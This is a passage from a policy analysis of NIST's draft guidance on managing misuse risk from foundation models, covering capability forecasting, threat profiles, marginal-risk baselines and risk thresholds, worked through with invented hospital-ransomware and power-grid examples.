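SIIA made a milder request, asking NIST to label such practices "aspirational" and give some indication of when technical guidance might follow. In a summary of the letter, its signatories Abbate and Lekas separated recommendations that developers can reasonably use today from those that depend on future research and technical standards.

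SIIA also wanted the label because lawmakers had begun to build NIST guidance into law. It gave Colorado's AI act as an example. A company can ignore voluntary advice that is impossible to follow, but it would break the law if a state made the same advice a legal duty.

SIIA's proposal is the better of the two because companies keep releasing models while researchers develop better methods. A company that waits for those methods before assessing misuse still has to decide whether to release its model, but with less information. The practices under Objective 1 also differ in how much new science they need. To write a threat profile, a developer needs to know about attackers and their methods, and experts can provide much of that knowledge. Estimating the probability that someone will use a particular model in a biological attack would require data and methods that nobody has.

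Schuett and colleagues agreed that there were no best practices for estimating risk, but concluded that NIST should therefore offer more guidance, as suggestions. They wanted the guidance to address whether estimates should be in numbers or words, who should make them, and how to combine estimates from several people.

They also asked NIST to recommend, particularly under Objective 1, that developers validate their tests and risk estimates, meaning check that these measure what they are supposed to measure. A test can fail in two ways:

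- A test lacks internal validity if the score doesn't reflect the capability. Schuett and colleagues gave the example of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to such weapons. A model might do well because it has memorised the answers. They also cited research in which models' scores on popular benchmarks changed substantially when researchers merely reordered the answer options.
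- A test lacks external validity if the capability is real but doesn't lead to the expected result in the world. A model might be able to help with a weapon, while its users fail to get that help out of it or can't make use of it.

Schuett and colleagues suggested looking for such errors by monitoring models after release, analysing threats, and running uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Forecasts need validation, as do tests of finished models. If an older model scored well only because it had memorised the answers, a forecast based on that score will contain the same error.

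The U.S. AI Safety Institute responded to the complaints about missing methods mainly with a footnote in the second draft. It wrote that developers may not yet be able to meet some objectives in full, and that the practices may then serve mainly to help them make progress. This is honest, but the institute did not say which objectives it meant. The footnote therefore gives developers and lawmakers no more information about whether a given practice is feasible than the list of difficulties already did.

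In its second draft, the institute also changed its definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome". SIIA had wanted individual practices labeled "aspirational", so neither definition met its request, but the new one is slightly further from its position.

### Context the developer cannot see

A developer that knows exactly what its model can do might still not know what other people will build with it. Princeton CITP (2024) argued that many of the most significant threats will probably come from AI agents, which use a model to take actions over time, rather than from models alone. A model that can write about hacking techniques poses a very different risk from an agent that finds a flaw in a program, exploits it and adapts when the defenders respond.

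A system built on a model can become more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change. Princeton CITP noted that people can improve an agent for a particular task, for instance by adding a tool that checks whether its code works. They can also use more computing power each time they run the model, perhaps by having it attempt a problem many times. Either change might increase offensive abilities as much as a new generation of models would. A developer's forecast can therefore become outdated after release because of changes made by people unknown to the developer.

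Princeton CITP wanted developers to do more to anticipate misuse, by writing scenarios for agents in areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations and by assessing how a model might work as one part of a larger system. It also asked them to identify the "attack surface" for each main threat, the place where an attacker would use the model's output. A developer can identify this place without knowing every user's intentions. For disinformation it is usually a social media platform, and for software flaws it might be the code that runs critical infrastructure.

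The Center for Data Innovation usefully distinguished predictable risks from those that depend on context. It treated chatbots as context-dependent, but they pose both kinds of risk. A developer can describe in advance the risk from a chatbot that can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, because few people have a good reason to ask how to spread a pathogen over a city. The same chatbot's ability to write a friendly message to a stranger is a risk only with some users. It would therefore make more sense to sort each model's threat profiles this way than to sort the models themselves.

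In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute took up much of what Princeton CITP had said about agents. In Appendix E, it asked developers to consider groups of capabilities that could let a model carry out an entire cyberattack, as well as its skill at individual tasks. In Appendix D, it recognised that users may improve a system in ways that nobody tried before release, and suggested that developers forecast how performance might rise as tools improve. It did not adopt the Center for Data Innovation's split.

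### The new order in the second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute rearranged Objective 1 so that the forecast comes first. It now has these three practices:

1. Forecast the planned model's capabilities using evidence from proxy models, which are models already in use that may have similar capabilities.
2. Write threat profiles based on the forecast. Each one identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, how far the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm.
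3. Estimate, for each profile, how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

Proxy models had a smaller role in the first draft. The institute mentioned them by name only under Practice 4.1, as a way to save effort when testing a finished model. If the new model performed much like an older one across a broad range of tests, the developer might be able to rely on the older model's results. In the second draft, proxy models became the basis of the forecast, and the institute suggested collecting more than test scores, including information on how often people misuse the proxy models, how useful the models are for real tasks that could do harm, and how well their safeguards work. This is an improvement, because a model that millions of people have used for a year provides evidence that laboratory tests can't.

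One weakness of this method is that a developer has to choose proxies with similar capabilities before it knows the capabilities of its own model. It has to rely on features it does know, such as size and training data, and the institute itself wrote that these have an uncertain relationship to what a model can do. This is hardest for a company trying to build the most capable model in the world, since no similar model exists. The institute suggested that developers also look at much weaker or stronger models, and give priority to testing for any misuse risk that a weaker one already presents. Looking at a weaker model can reveal that a risk deserves attention, but not how large the risk will become in a more capable one.

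The chain of tasks addresses the unclear link between capability and harm. The institute explained that an attacker usually must complete several tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Breaking an attack into tasks shows where a better model would make a difference and where it wouldn't, for example because the attacker still lacks a laboratory. The institute added that one capability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a national government would make different use of a model's ability to find software flaws.

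The third step also changed. In the first draft, developers were to estimate how often attackers might try to misuse the model. They now estimate how likely harm is, taking into account the attackers' number, motives and abilities, the physical barriers they face, and how well society can defend itself. They also compare the model with tools that attackers already have. The new assessment is closer to what people want to know, because a failed attempt may hurt nobody, but it requires much more knowledge of the world outside the company.

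### Who describes the attackers

For chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute did not expect developers to have all the knowledge needed to anticipate misuse. Under Appendix D, developers assess the model's technical capabilities and how these might make an attack easier. Government agencies, which have sensitive information about past incidents and current threats, can supply threat profiles and explain which factors determine whether an attack succeeds.

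The barriers in Appendix D are technical, operational or motivational. Technical barriers include the hands-on skill needed for laboratory work, and the institute thought models might lower these most easily. Operational barriers include the cost of equipment and suppliers' checks on their customers. A model might suggest a method that needs less equipment, though it can't provide a laboratory. Motivational barriers include fear of being caught and the belief that the project is too difficult, which an assistant's patient and encouraging responses might weaken.

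This division is the institute's best answer to the objection about context, at least for these weapons. A software company cannot know how many groups want to release a pathogen, and having each company guess would be unwise. But the institute did not name an agency that would provide threat profiles or describe how a company would request them. It said only that future work may explore how to combine public and private expertise. A company with no government contacts would have to rely on the appendix's three brief descriptions of non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

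The institute also limited the work involved, writing that developers mainly need detailed profiles when a model may give malicious actors chemical or biological capabilities beyond those now available to them. In other cases, it wrote, a comparison with proxy models is usually enough. Schuett and colleagues had similarly suggested that developers of less capable models write fewer and less detailed profiles.

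Developers can do more of the work of anticipating misuse themselves when the misuse is cyberattacks, because these are common and many organisations publish data on their number and cost. In Appendix E, the institute referred developers to such data and to existing cybersecurity catalogues of attackers' techniques.

### A forecast worked through

In the earlier example of a developer worried about gangs extorting money from hospitals, the proxy is the developer's previous model, which has been in use for a year. It completes 30% of a set of practice break-ins (all figures here are invented). Security firms report that gangs already use it to research hospitals and write deceptive emails, but rarely to move through a network once inside, because it loses track of what it has done. The new model will have much more training, so the developer forecasts a score of about 50% and expects it to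 improve particularly at moving through networks.

The developer then writes the gang's chain of tasks and asks security experts how long each would take.

| Task | Hours with existing tools | Hours with the planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a hospital and research its staff | 5 | 5 |
| Trick someone into giving access | 5 | 5 |
| Get from the first computer to the important servers | 30 | 14 |
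| Copy and lock the files | 10 | 10 |
| Negotiate the ransom | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 64 |

The model saves 16 of 80 hours, or 20%. A gang that works the same number of hours could therefore carry out 25% more attacks (80 ÷ 64 = 1.25). The U.S. AI Safety Institute used the same percentages in an example in Appendix E. If gangs now carry out 200 such attacks a year at an average cost of $5 million, the attacks cause $1 billion in harm a year, and the model would add $250 million.

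The developer should also try other values for the hours saved, because the forecast is uncertain. If the model saved only 8 hours per attack, it would add about $111 million in harm, and if it saved 24, about $429 million. The harm grows faster than the hours saved because each additional hour is a larger share of the time an attack still takes. If the model saved the expected 16 hours and also took over most of the negotiation, saving another 24, each attack would take 40 hours. The gangs could then carry out twice as many attacks, adding $1 billion in harm. Underestimating the model's capability is therefore a more expensive mistake than overestimating it by the same number of hours.

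This calculation covers only what the institute called automation, where attackers do more with the same resources. A model might also make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let people who couldn't attack before do so. The institute warned that even automation is unlikely to be this simple. Extra attacks might be less profitable because the easiest targets are gone, or cheaper attacks might attract new criminals. The weakest step in this example is an earlier one, where the developer converts a score of 50% into 16 hours saved, because no formula exists for it and it depends on the experts' judgement.

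Suppose a year after release the gangs have carried out 220 attacks instead of the predicted 250. The developer can't tell from this number alone what it got wrong. The model may have been less capable than expected, the gangs may have preferred another one, or the hospitals may have improved their defences. If the developer recorded its prediction for each step, it can at least check the ones that are easy to measure, such as the test score.

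### Cyber capabilities in 2025 and 2026

Hacking is a good test of forecasts based on earlier models, because researchers have measured successive generations on similar tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon" for cyber tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model can complete by itself with a given reliability.

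According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the British institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

- Doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times as long

A developer that used the November figure to forecast a model one year ahead would have expected a time horizon less than half as long as the February figure implies. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon "substantially exceeded" even the faster February trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The British institute had results from many companies'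 models, so a single developer with one or two proxies would probably not have forecast more accurately.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The cybersecurity firm compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges involving real software and hardware. Anyone forecasting Astra's abilities would naturally have used Sol as a proxy.

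| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 times |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2 times |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 times |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | None |

Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so its results did not suggest that the next model would improve most on the easy ones. A forecaster who expected steady progress could have been roughly right about the medium challenges but badly wrong about the easy ones. On another of Irregular's tests, which requires a model to carry out a full attack and recover from its own failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

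The method in the second draft would still have been useful here. Sol could already solve some of the challenges, so any developer following Practice 1.1 would have listed hacking as a risk and tested for it. The developer would probably have underestimated the danger, but tests of the finished model would correct that error before release. Decisions made before training, such as how well to protect the model from theft, would still have to rely on the forecast.

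The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute saw the gains as a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer that expects its next model to be better at programming should also expect it to be better at hacking, even if it never trains the model to attack anything. Past scores on hacking tests alone may be a poor guide to how well the next model will hack.

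Rapid gains on tests need not mean equally rapid growth in harm. The UK AI Security Institute noted that its tests used simulated networks without active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. It also warned that its results on how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. Developers of open-weight models can therefore learn from the leading closed models which capabilities their own models may gain, but they cannot tell when this might happen.

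The most useful recommendation in Objective 1 may be the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice to test the model more often during development and plan for stronger protections when forecasts are uncertain. To judge how uncertain its forecasts are, a developer needs a record of its past errors. In the first draft, the institute suggested keeping the capability estimates made before development together with the measurements made afterwards, which would have produced such a record. In the second draft, it replaced this with a comparison between past risk predictions and the actual impact of proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible". Impact matters more than test scores, but evidence of it may take years to appear and may never be clear. A developer can check a capability forecast as soon as it tests the finished model. If its last two forecasts were too low, it has good reason to plan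 for the high end of the next one.

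## Measuring only the risk a model adds

In the hospital example, gangs already caused $1 billion in harm a year, and the developer counted only its new model's marginal risk, the $250 million in harm that the model would add. Several commenters wanted NIST to judge models this way, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the idea into the scope of the second draft. But the draft gives developers a lot of freedom to choose what they compare their models with, and that choice can change the estimate of marginal risk more than tenfold.

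Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so marginal risk is the difference between two such products:

marginal risk = (p₁ × H₁) − (p₀ × H₀)

Here p₁ and H₁ are the probability and size of the harm if the developer releases the model, and p₀ and H₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. The baseline is the situation without the model. The absolute risk is p₁ × H₁, with no baseline risk subtracted.

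Subtracting a baseline excludes the danger that exists whatever the developer does. For example, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015, years before anyone could ask a chatbot for help. If a company withheld its products whenever the absolute risk of such an attack was above some limit, it might have to withhold even products that add nothing to that risk, such as a spelling checker.

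### Where the standard comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the most influential version of the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about open-weight models, and they wanted to know what these add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as search engines. They proposed six steps, illustrated here with an attack on a power grid:

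1. Identify the threat. A criminal group might use a model to find flaws in the software that controls the grid.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how likely and how harmful such an attack is with the tools the group already has.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as the grid operator's monitoring.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what the model lets the group do beyond this, given those defences.
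5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. The operator might use the same model to find and repair the flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies with these steps and found that researchers often disagreed because they looked at different steps and made different assumptions. They concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

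The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a similar standard in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden's executive order had called for. The agency considered the risks and benefits that open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. It wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to keep collecting and evaluating evidence so that it could act quickly if necessary.

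NTIA published this report on 30 July 2024, four days after NIST released its first draft. Both agencies belong to the Commerce Department, so commenters could compare the report with the draft.

### What commenters asked for

The AI Alliance's *Comment on NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* asked NIST to align the guidance explicitly with NTIA's standard. It argued that this would keep precautions in proportion to the risk a model really poses, and it described a growing consensus in favour of the approach. As evidence, it quoted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The forum's advice was milder than the rule the coalition wanted, saying only that risk evaluators should "in many cases" consider measuring the marginal risk.

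Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, made the harshest criticism. He wrote that NIST ignored marginal risk and benefit, and that the two agencies had taken "irreconcilable positions" on open models. He called the deployment practices "flatly hostile" to such models because NIST told developers to withhold access until they had managed the risk and did not tell them to count the benefits of wider access. He also objected that several suggested safeguards, such as returning to an earlier version of a model, are impossible once people have downloaded the model. He wanted NIST to issue separate documents for open and closed models, or at least to mark which practices apply to each.

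Researchers at Stanford asked for less in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024). They supported the draft overall and called its recommendations useful, but wanted the institute to affirm that practices such as monitoring an API should not discourage developers from releasing models openly "absent evidence of marginal risk". Rishi Bommasani, who had written the 2024 paper with Kapoor, also signed this comment.

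The Stanford proposal would favour release when evidence of marginal risk is inconclusive. NTIA had just found that the evidence was inconclusive in both directions. The rule would also favour release by a developer that had no evidence of marginal risk because it never looked for any. It therefore makes sense only if developers must first run tests that could find a problem.

### Whether the first draft ignored marginal risk

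Jung's main charge was wrong. He acknowledged that two practices, one on forecasting a model's capabilities and one on measuring them, contained something close to marginal-risk analysis, but he overlooked a clearer case. In Practice 1.2, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor". The institute cited the Kapoor paper in support of this recommendation and again in its list of difficulties, where it noted that existing tools may serve attackers better than foundation models do.

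The first draft in fact covered most of the paper's six steps, as a comparison with both drafts shows.

| Step in the Kapoor paper | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Threat profiles | Threat profiles that include the attacker's chain of tasks |
| Existing risk | Comparison with the attacker's other resources | Baseline of existing models and digital tools |
| Existing defences | Measures outside the model that would stop the harm | Physical barriers and society's preparedness |
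| Evidence of marginal risk | Effect on the scale, cost and effectiveness of attacks | The same, plus how common and frequent attacks are |
| Ease of defence | No separate recommendation | New estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable |
| Uncertainty | In capability forecasts, capability tests and the margin of safety before release | The same, plus the risk assessment as a whole |

Under Practice 2.1, NIST told developers to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when they set their limits, so Jung's further claim that it mentioned weighing benefits only once, in a note on the last page, is wrong. His claim that the agencies' positions were irreconcilable is too strong, because NTIA was advising on whether the government should restrict a whole class of models, while NIST was advising companies on what to do before releasing their own. NTIA also wrote that the risks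 of open and closed models should both be managed, by different means if necessary.

The first draft lacked a general rule. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to make the comparison when they assessed a threat, then told them to widen access only if the risk was within their tolerance. It did not say whether the tolerance applied to the absolute risk or only to the risk the model added. Under Practice 4.2, developers were to justify a claim that misuse was unlikely by verifying that a well-resourced red team could not misuse the model. A model could fail that test even if the red team could have done the same damage with a free model already on the internet. The commenters were therefore right that a developer could follow the draft and end up with an absolute standard.

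### The rule in the second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute added one sentence to the statement of scope, limiting the document to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". It cited the NTIA report and the Kapoor paper in support. Under Practice 1.3, it told developers to account for the tools attackers already have, including existing models, and to assess marginal risk "relative to that baseline". It also replaced the strict red-team test with a question about whether a red team can misuse the model, so a red team's success alone no longer contradicts the guidance.

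This gave the AI Alliance most of what it wanted on marginal risk, but NTIA had asked how much risk is added by making a model's weights public, while NIST asks how much the model itself adds, whether it is open or closed. The difference matters when a company already sells access to a model and is considering publishing the weights. NTIA's comparison isolates the effect of publishing, including the loss of any safeguards the company runs on its own servers. NIST's comparison gives the same answer only if the developer uses the model it already sells, with those safeguards, as the baseline.

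The institute did less about benefits, the other half of NTIA's standard. It replaced the sentence in Practice 2.1 about weighing a model's benefits against its misuse risks with advice to consider the costs and benefits of the planned protections. CDT's second-round letter nevertheless welcomed "more robust guidance" on weighing benefits against risks. That description fits Appendix D better than the main text, because the appendix lists the potential benefits of each group of chemical and biological abilities beside the risks. CDT did not comment on marginal risk.

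The new scope also does not fit well with the rest of the document. The glossary still defines misuse risk as the full probability and size of a harm, with no baseline subtracted. Before release, the developer estimates the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, and compares it with the organisation's tolerance. A model with weak safeguards may have a high residual risk but a low marginal risk if attackers already have something just as good. The scope statement suggests that only the marginal risk counts, but the institute did not repeat this where the document covers the release decision.

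### A worked example

In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested estimating the risk a model adds for rare, severe events by multiplying the harm by the increase in likelihood. For example, if a successful attack on a regional power grid would cause $20 billion in harm (an invented figure), a developer would multiply that amount by how much its new model raises the probability of such an attack.

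With the new model available, experts put the chance of a successful attack in the coming year at 2.5%. The absolute risk is therefore:

0.025 × $20 billion = $500 million a year

The marginal risk depends on what the developer assumes attackers would otherwise have.

| Baseline | Chance of attack | Baseline risk | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | $200 million | $300 million |
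| Older open-weight models | 1.6% | $320 million | $180 million |
| Today's best model, without safeguards | 2.4% | $480 million | $20 million |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row. A developer that tolerates $100 million in added risk would withhold it under the first two comparisons and release it under the last. If the $100 million limit applied to absolute risk instead, the developer could never release anything, because the risk was already $200 million before AI existed.

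The last row also assumes that attackers can use the full abilities of today's best model, but the company that owns it might block most dangerous requests. If the chance of an attack is only 1.7% with those safeguards in place, an unguarded new model adds 0.8 percentage points, or $160 million, which is eight times as much. A developer should therefore compare its model with what attackers can get from other models, which a comparison of test scores won't show.

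The calculation so far assumes that every successful attack does the same damage. If the new model also made attacks more severe, raising the harm from $20 billion to $24 billion, the absolute risk would be $600 million, which is $120 million more than the risk from today's unguarded best model. A developer that looked only at probability would count just $20 million of that increase.

### Choosing and measuring the baseline

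The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two baselines that developers use. Some compare their model with a historical standard fixed at a particular time, and others measure what it adds to the risk that exists now. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers' baselines also include human performance, and there is still no baseline that all of them share. Two companies can therefore both report a low marginal risk but have measured it against different baselines.

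In an uplift study, the baseline is whatever the researchers give the group that works without the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers who study weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet searches. The paper also recommends comparisons with other language models, but warns against relying on those comparisons alone.

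The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited one such study, by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, in both drafts. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

A small study that finds no added risk is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it can miss a large effect. If none of 30 novices completes a dangerous task with a model's help, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised using enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about. It also suggested studying the best performers closely, because a few of them may pose a serious risk even if the average barely improves.

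The average can also mislead because, as the institute pointed out, marginal risk (which it calls a model's "counterfactual effect" in Appendix D) differs between attackers. A professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would raise the chance of success from 5% to 5.5% for each of 10 expert groups and from 0.01% to 0.1% for each of 1,000 novices. It would add 0.05 expected successful attacks by experts and 0.9 by novices. A developer that tested the model only with experts would miss almost all of the added risk.

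The baseline is hard to estimate for rare events. The institute acknowledged that there is little historical data on chemical and biological attacks, and that a developer may find no baseline for new abilities in biological design. The baseline for cybercrime is easier to estimate because there is plenty of published data. The method therefore works better for harms that are already common than for the unprecedented ones that worry many safety researchers most.

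Measuring absolute risk involves most of these problems too. A developer can't estimate the absolute risk of a grid attack without knowing how often such attacks happen and how well operators defend against them. Comparing two models is often easier than measuring the danger of either. The institute's example in Appendix E is hacking puzzles, which are too artificial to show how well a model would attack real software but can indicate whether it is more capable than models already available.

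Relative tests still need a sensible reference point. In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described a model A that laboratory studies had found to provide "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis", and suggested that a developer might judge the risk from its model B manageable because B scored much lower than A on related questions. But B could still be dangerous. The example would work if the studies had found that A gave too little help to matter, so the institute may have meant to write "insufficient". A developer could use the current wording to justify releasing a model by pointing to a more dangerous one.

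### How small additions accumulate

Even perfectly measured marginal risk can mislead if each new model becomes part of the next one's baseline. In the grid example, suppose every developer accepts up to $25 million a year in added risk, measured against the best model already available. Ten companies release models one after another, each raising the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. Each release adds $20 million a year, which is within the limit. Together, the ten releases raise the chance from 2.4% to 3.4% and add $200 million a year, eight times the limit for a single release.

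The problem is worse if developers set their limits as percentages. If each release raises the existing risk by 5%, the risk roughly doubles after 14 releases (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98) and quadruples after 28. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns of such exponential growth and calls judging each open-weight release only against earlier ones "a slippery slope".

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by experts from many countries, calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. The report still considers marginal risk important for keeping precautions in proportion. It proposes that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk with it.

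In the example, a regulator might allow at most $100 million in added risk above the level on a fixed date. The first five releases would use that up, and the sixth company would have to add stronger safeguards or wait. This stops the accumulation but may be unfair to the sixth company, because its model is no more dangerous than the other five. Someone would also have to keep track of the total, which nobody does under the NIST guidance because each company sets its own tolerance.

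A limit of this kind also has to be a number, or at least something that people can add up. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Any such number would be rough because the estimates are so uncertain, but a rough total would at least show whether the risk was rising.

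Risk need not accumulate, because defences can improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. If grid operators used AI to repair their software and halved every probability in the example, the absolute risk with the new model would fall from $500 million to $250 million, and the new model would add $10 million over today's best model instead of $20 million. The U.S. AI Safety Institute allowed for this when it told developers to update their estimates as vulnerability rises or falls. It did not tell them to record the total change in risk since a fixed date, which would have been a simple addition to the documentation for Practice 1.3. A developer could then report both how much its model adds to the risk today and how far the risk has risen since that date.

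### When a rival's release becomes an excuse

A moving baseline also affects how companies respond to each other's releases. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, its competitors can truthfully say that a similar release of their own would add little risk.

Several companies have made this reasoning part of their safety frameworks, which are their own policies on which dangers to test for and what to do about them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general. It describes provisions that let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protections.

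OpenAI added such a provision in April 2025, according to the news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Before OpenAI weakens its safeguards, the provision requires it to confirm that the competitor's release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

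The argument for these provisions is that a company that keeps strict safeguards after such a release may lose customers without making anyone safer, because attackers would use the other model. Strict safeguards also hinder honest users, such as security researchers whose requests a cautious model refuses. That harm has no offsetting benefit if the safeguards no longer prevent any attacks.

That argument holds only if the competitor's model is a real substitute. Attackers may not have found it, may find it harder to use, or may lose access if its owner withdraws it or repairs its safeguards. A second unguarded model makes each of these obstacles less likely to stop them. OpenAI's condition that its protections remain stronger than the competitor's prevents companies from repeatedly weakening their protections below one another's, but every other company could still lower its protections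 to just above those of the least careful one.

Marginal risk can also mislead when several companies act at once. Suppose two companies release equally capable, unguarded models on the same day, and either model alone would raise the chance of a grid attack from 1.7% to 2.5%. Each company can point out that its own model adds nothing given the other's release, yet together the two releases add $160 million a year in expected harm. Marginal risk correctly measures what would change if one company withheld its model, but a government, or an industry trying to agree on a common standard, needs to know what would change if both did.

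The second draft offers little protection against this. The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed "existing models" among the tools in the baseline and did not distinguish responsible releases from reckless ones. It could have told developers to leave recent releases by competitors out of the baseline, or to explain publicly when they rely on them.

Interest in the approach has continued, especially for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of an open-weight release on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified evaluation. This is easy to apply, but a model's tier could change even if the model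 stayed the same. If the best closed models became twice as capable next year, an open model that needs a full set of tests today might need only simplified evaluation, although attackers could do just as much with it.

The framework recognises that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm an open model might cause later. It also reports that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. More than two years after commenters asked NIST to adopt marginal risk as a standard, most evaluators still had not collected the evidence needed to apply it.

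## When to delay or stop a model

An estimate of risk, whether absolute or marginal, affects a developer's decisions only if some result would make it hold a model back. In Practice 2.1 of the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to decide when to do this by setting a limit on misuse risk, called a risk threshold, for each threat profile. The developer compares the risk with these limits before building a more capable model and again before release.

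Before building the model, the developer estimates risk from the capabilities it expects and the probability of theft, and should "adjust or halt further development" while that risk is above the limit. If the risk is too high before release, the developer decides whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

Separate limits for each profile can add up to a much larger overall risk, which the institute did not address. A developer with 20 independent profiles that accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster from each accepts a yearly chance of about 2% overall. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the U.S. space industry dealt with this problem. Rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three, replaced them.

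### The case against deciding by risk estimates

Schuett and Anderljung also signed the letter from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In it, Schuett and colleagues called the recommendations on risk thresholds appropriate in general but objected to how NIST wanted developers to use them. They first complained that NIST had used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" without defining either or explaining the difference, and in one place had applied "risk threshold" to the risk of theft, which is only one cause of harm. They defined a threshold as a preset value above which a model needs additional protections. They also defined four more specific terms, given here with an example of each. The first three examples are invented.

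| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | A limit on the probability and severity of harm | The yearly chance that criminals use the model to cause $1 billion in damage may rise by at most one percentage point |
| Capability threshold | A limit on what a model can do unless adequate protections are in place | If the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the developer releases it only with safeguards that expert red teams have failed to break |
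| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the protections | The developer never releases a model that can design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature |
| Training compute threshold | A limit on the computation used in training | The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk" |

Their objection, which Koessler and colleagues had set out at greater length in their paper, has five steps:

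1. If a developer decides by comparing an estimate with a limit, the decision is only as good as the estimate.
2. Estimates of the risk from AI are still unreliable, partly because there are so few past incidents to learn from.
3. Developers can measure what a model can do much more reliably, so a test of capability is a better trigger for a decision.
4. Capability is only a rough guide to harm, however, and a developer needs some reason to set the limit at one level of capability and not another. It can get that reason from a risk threshold, by working out how capable a model would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.
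5. Risk estimates can still inform the final decision along with other considerations, and can count for more as they improve.

The hospital example shows how the fourth step might work. Each attack took a gang 80 hours, and the attacks together caused $1 billion in harm a year. If a model saves *h* hours per attack and the gangs work as much as before, the added harm is:

$1 billion × *h* / (80 − *h*)

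Suppose the developer's risk threshold is $100 million in added harm a year. The formula gives that amount when *h* is about 7.3. The developer can therefore set its capability threshold at seven hours saved and test the model by timing security experts on a practice attack, with and without it. If the model saves more than seven hours, the developer releases it only with safeguards that stop the gangs from getting enough of this help to exceed the risk threshold.

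The limit still depends on an unreliable estimate. If the gangs were really causing $2 billion in harm a year, the limit should have been 3.8 hours. Making the estimate earlier is still worthwhile, because the developer can take its time, consult outsiders, and settle the number before it has a finished product waiting for release.

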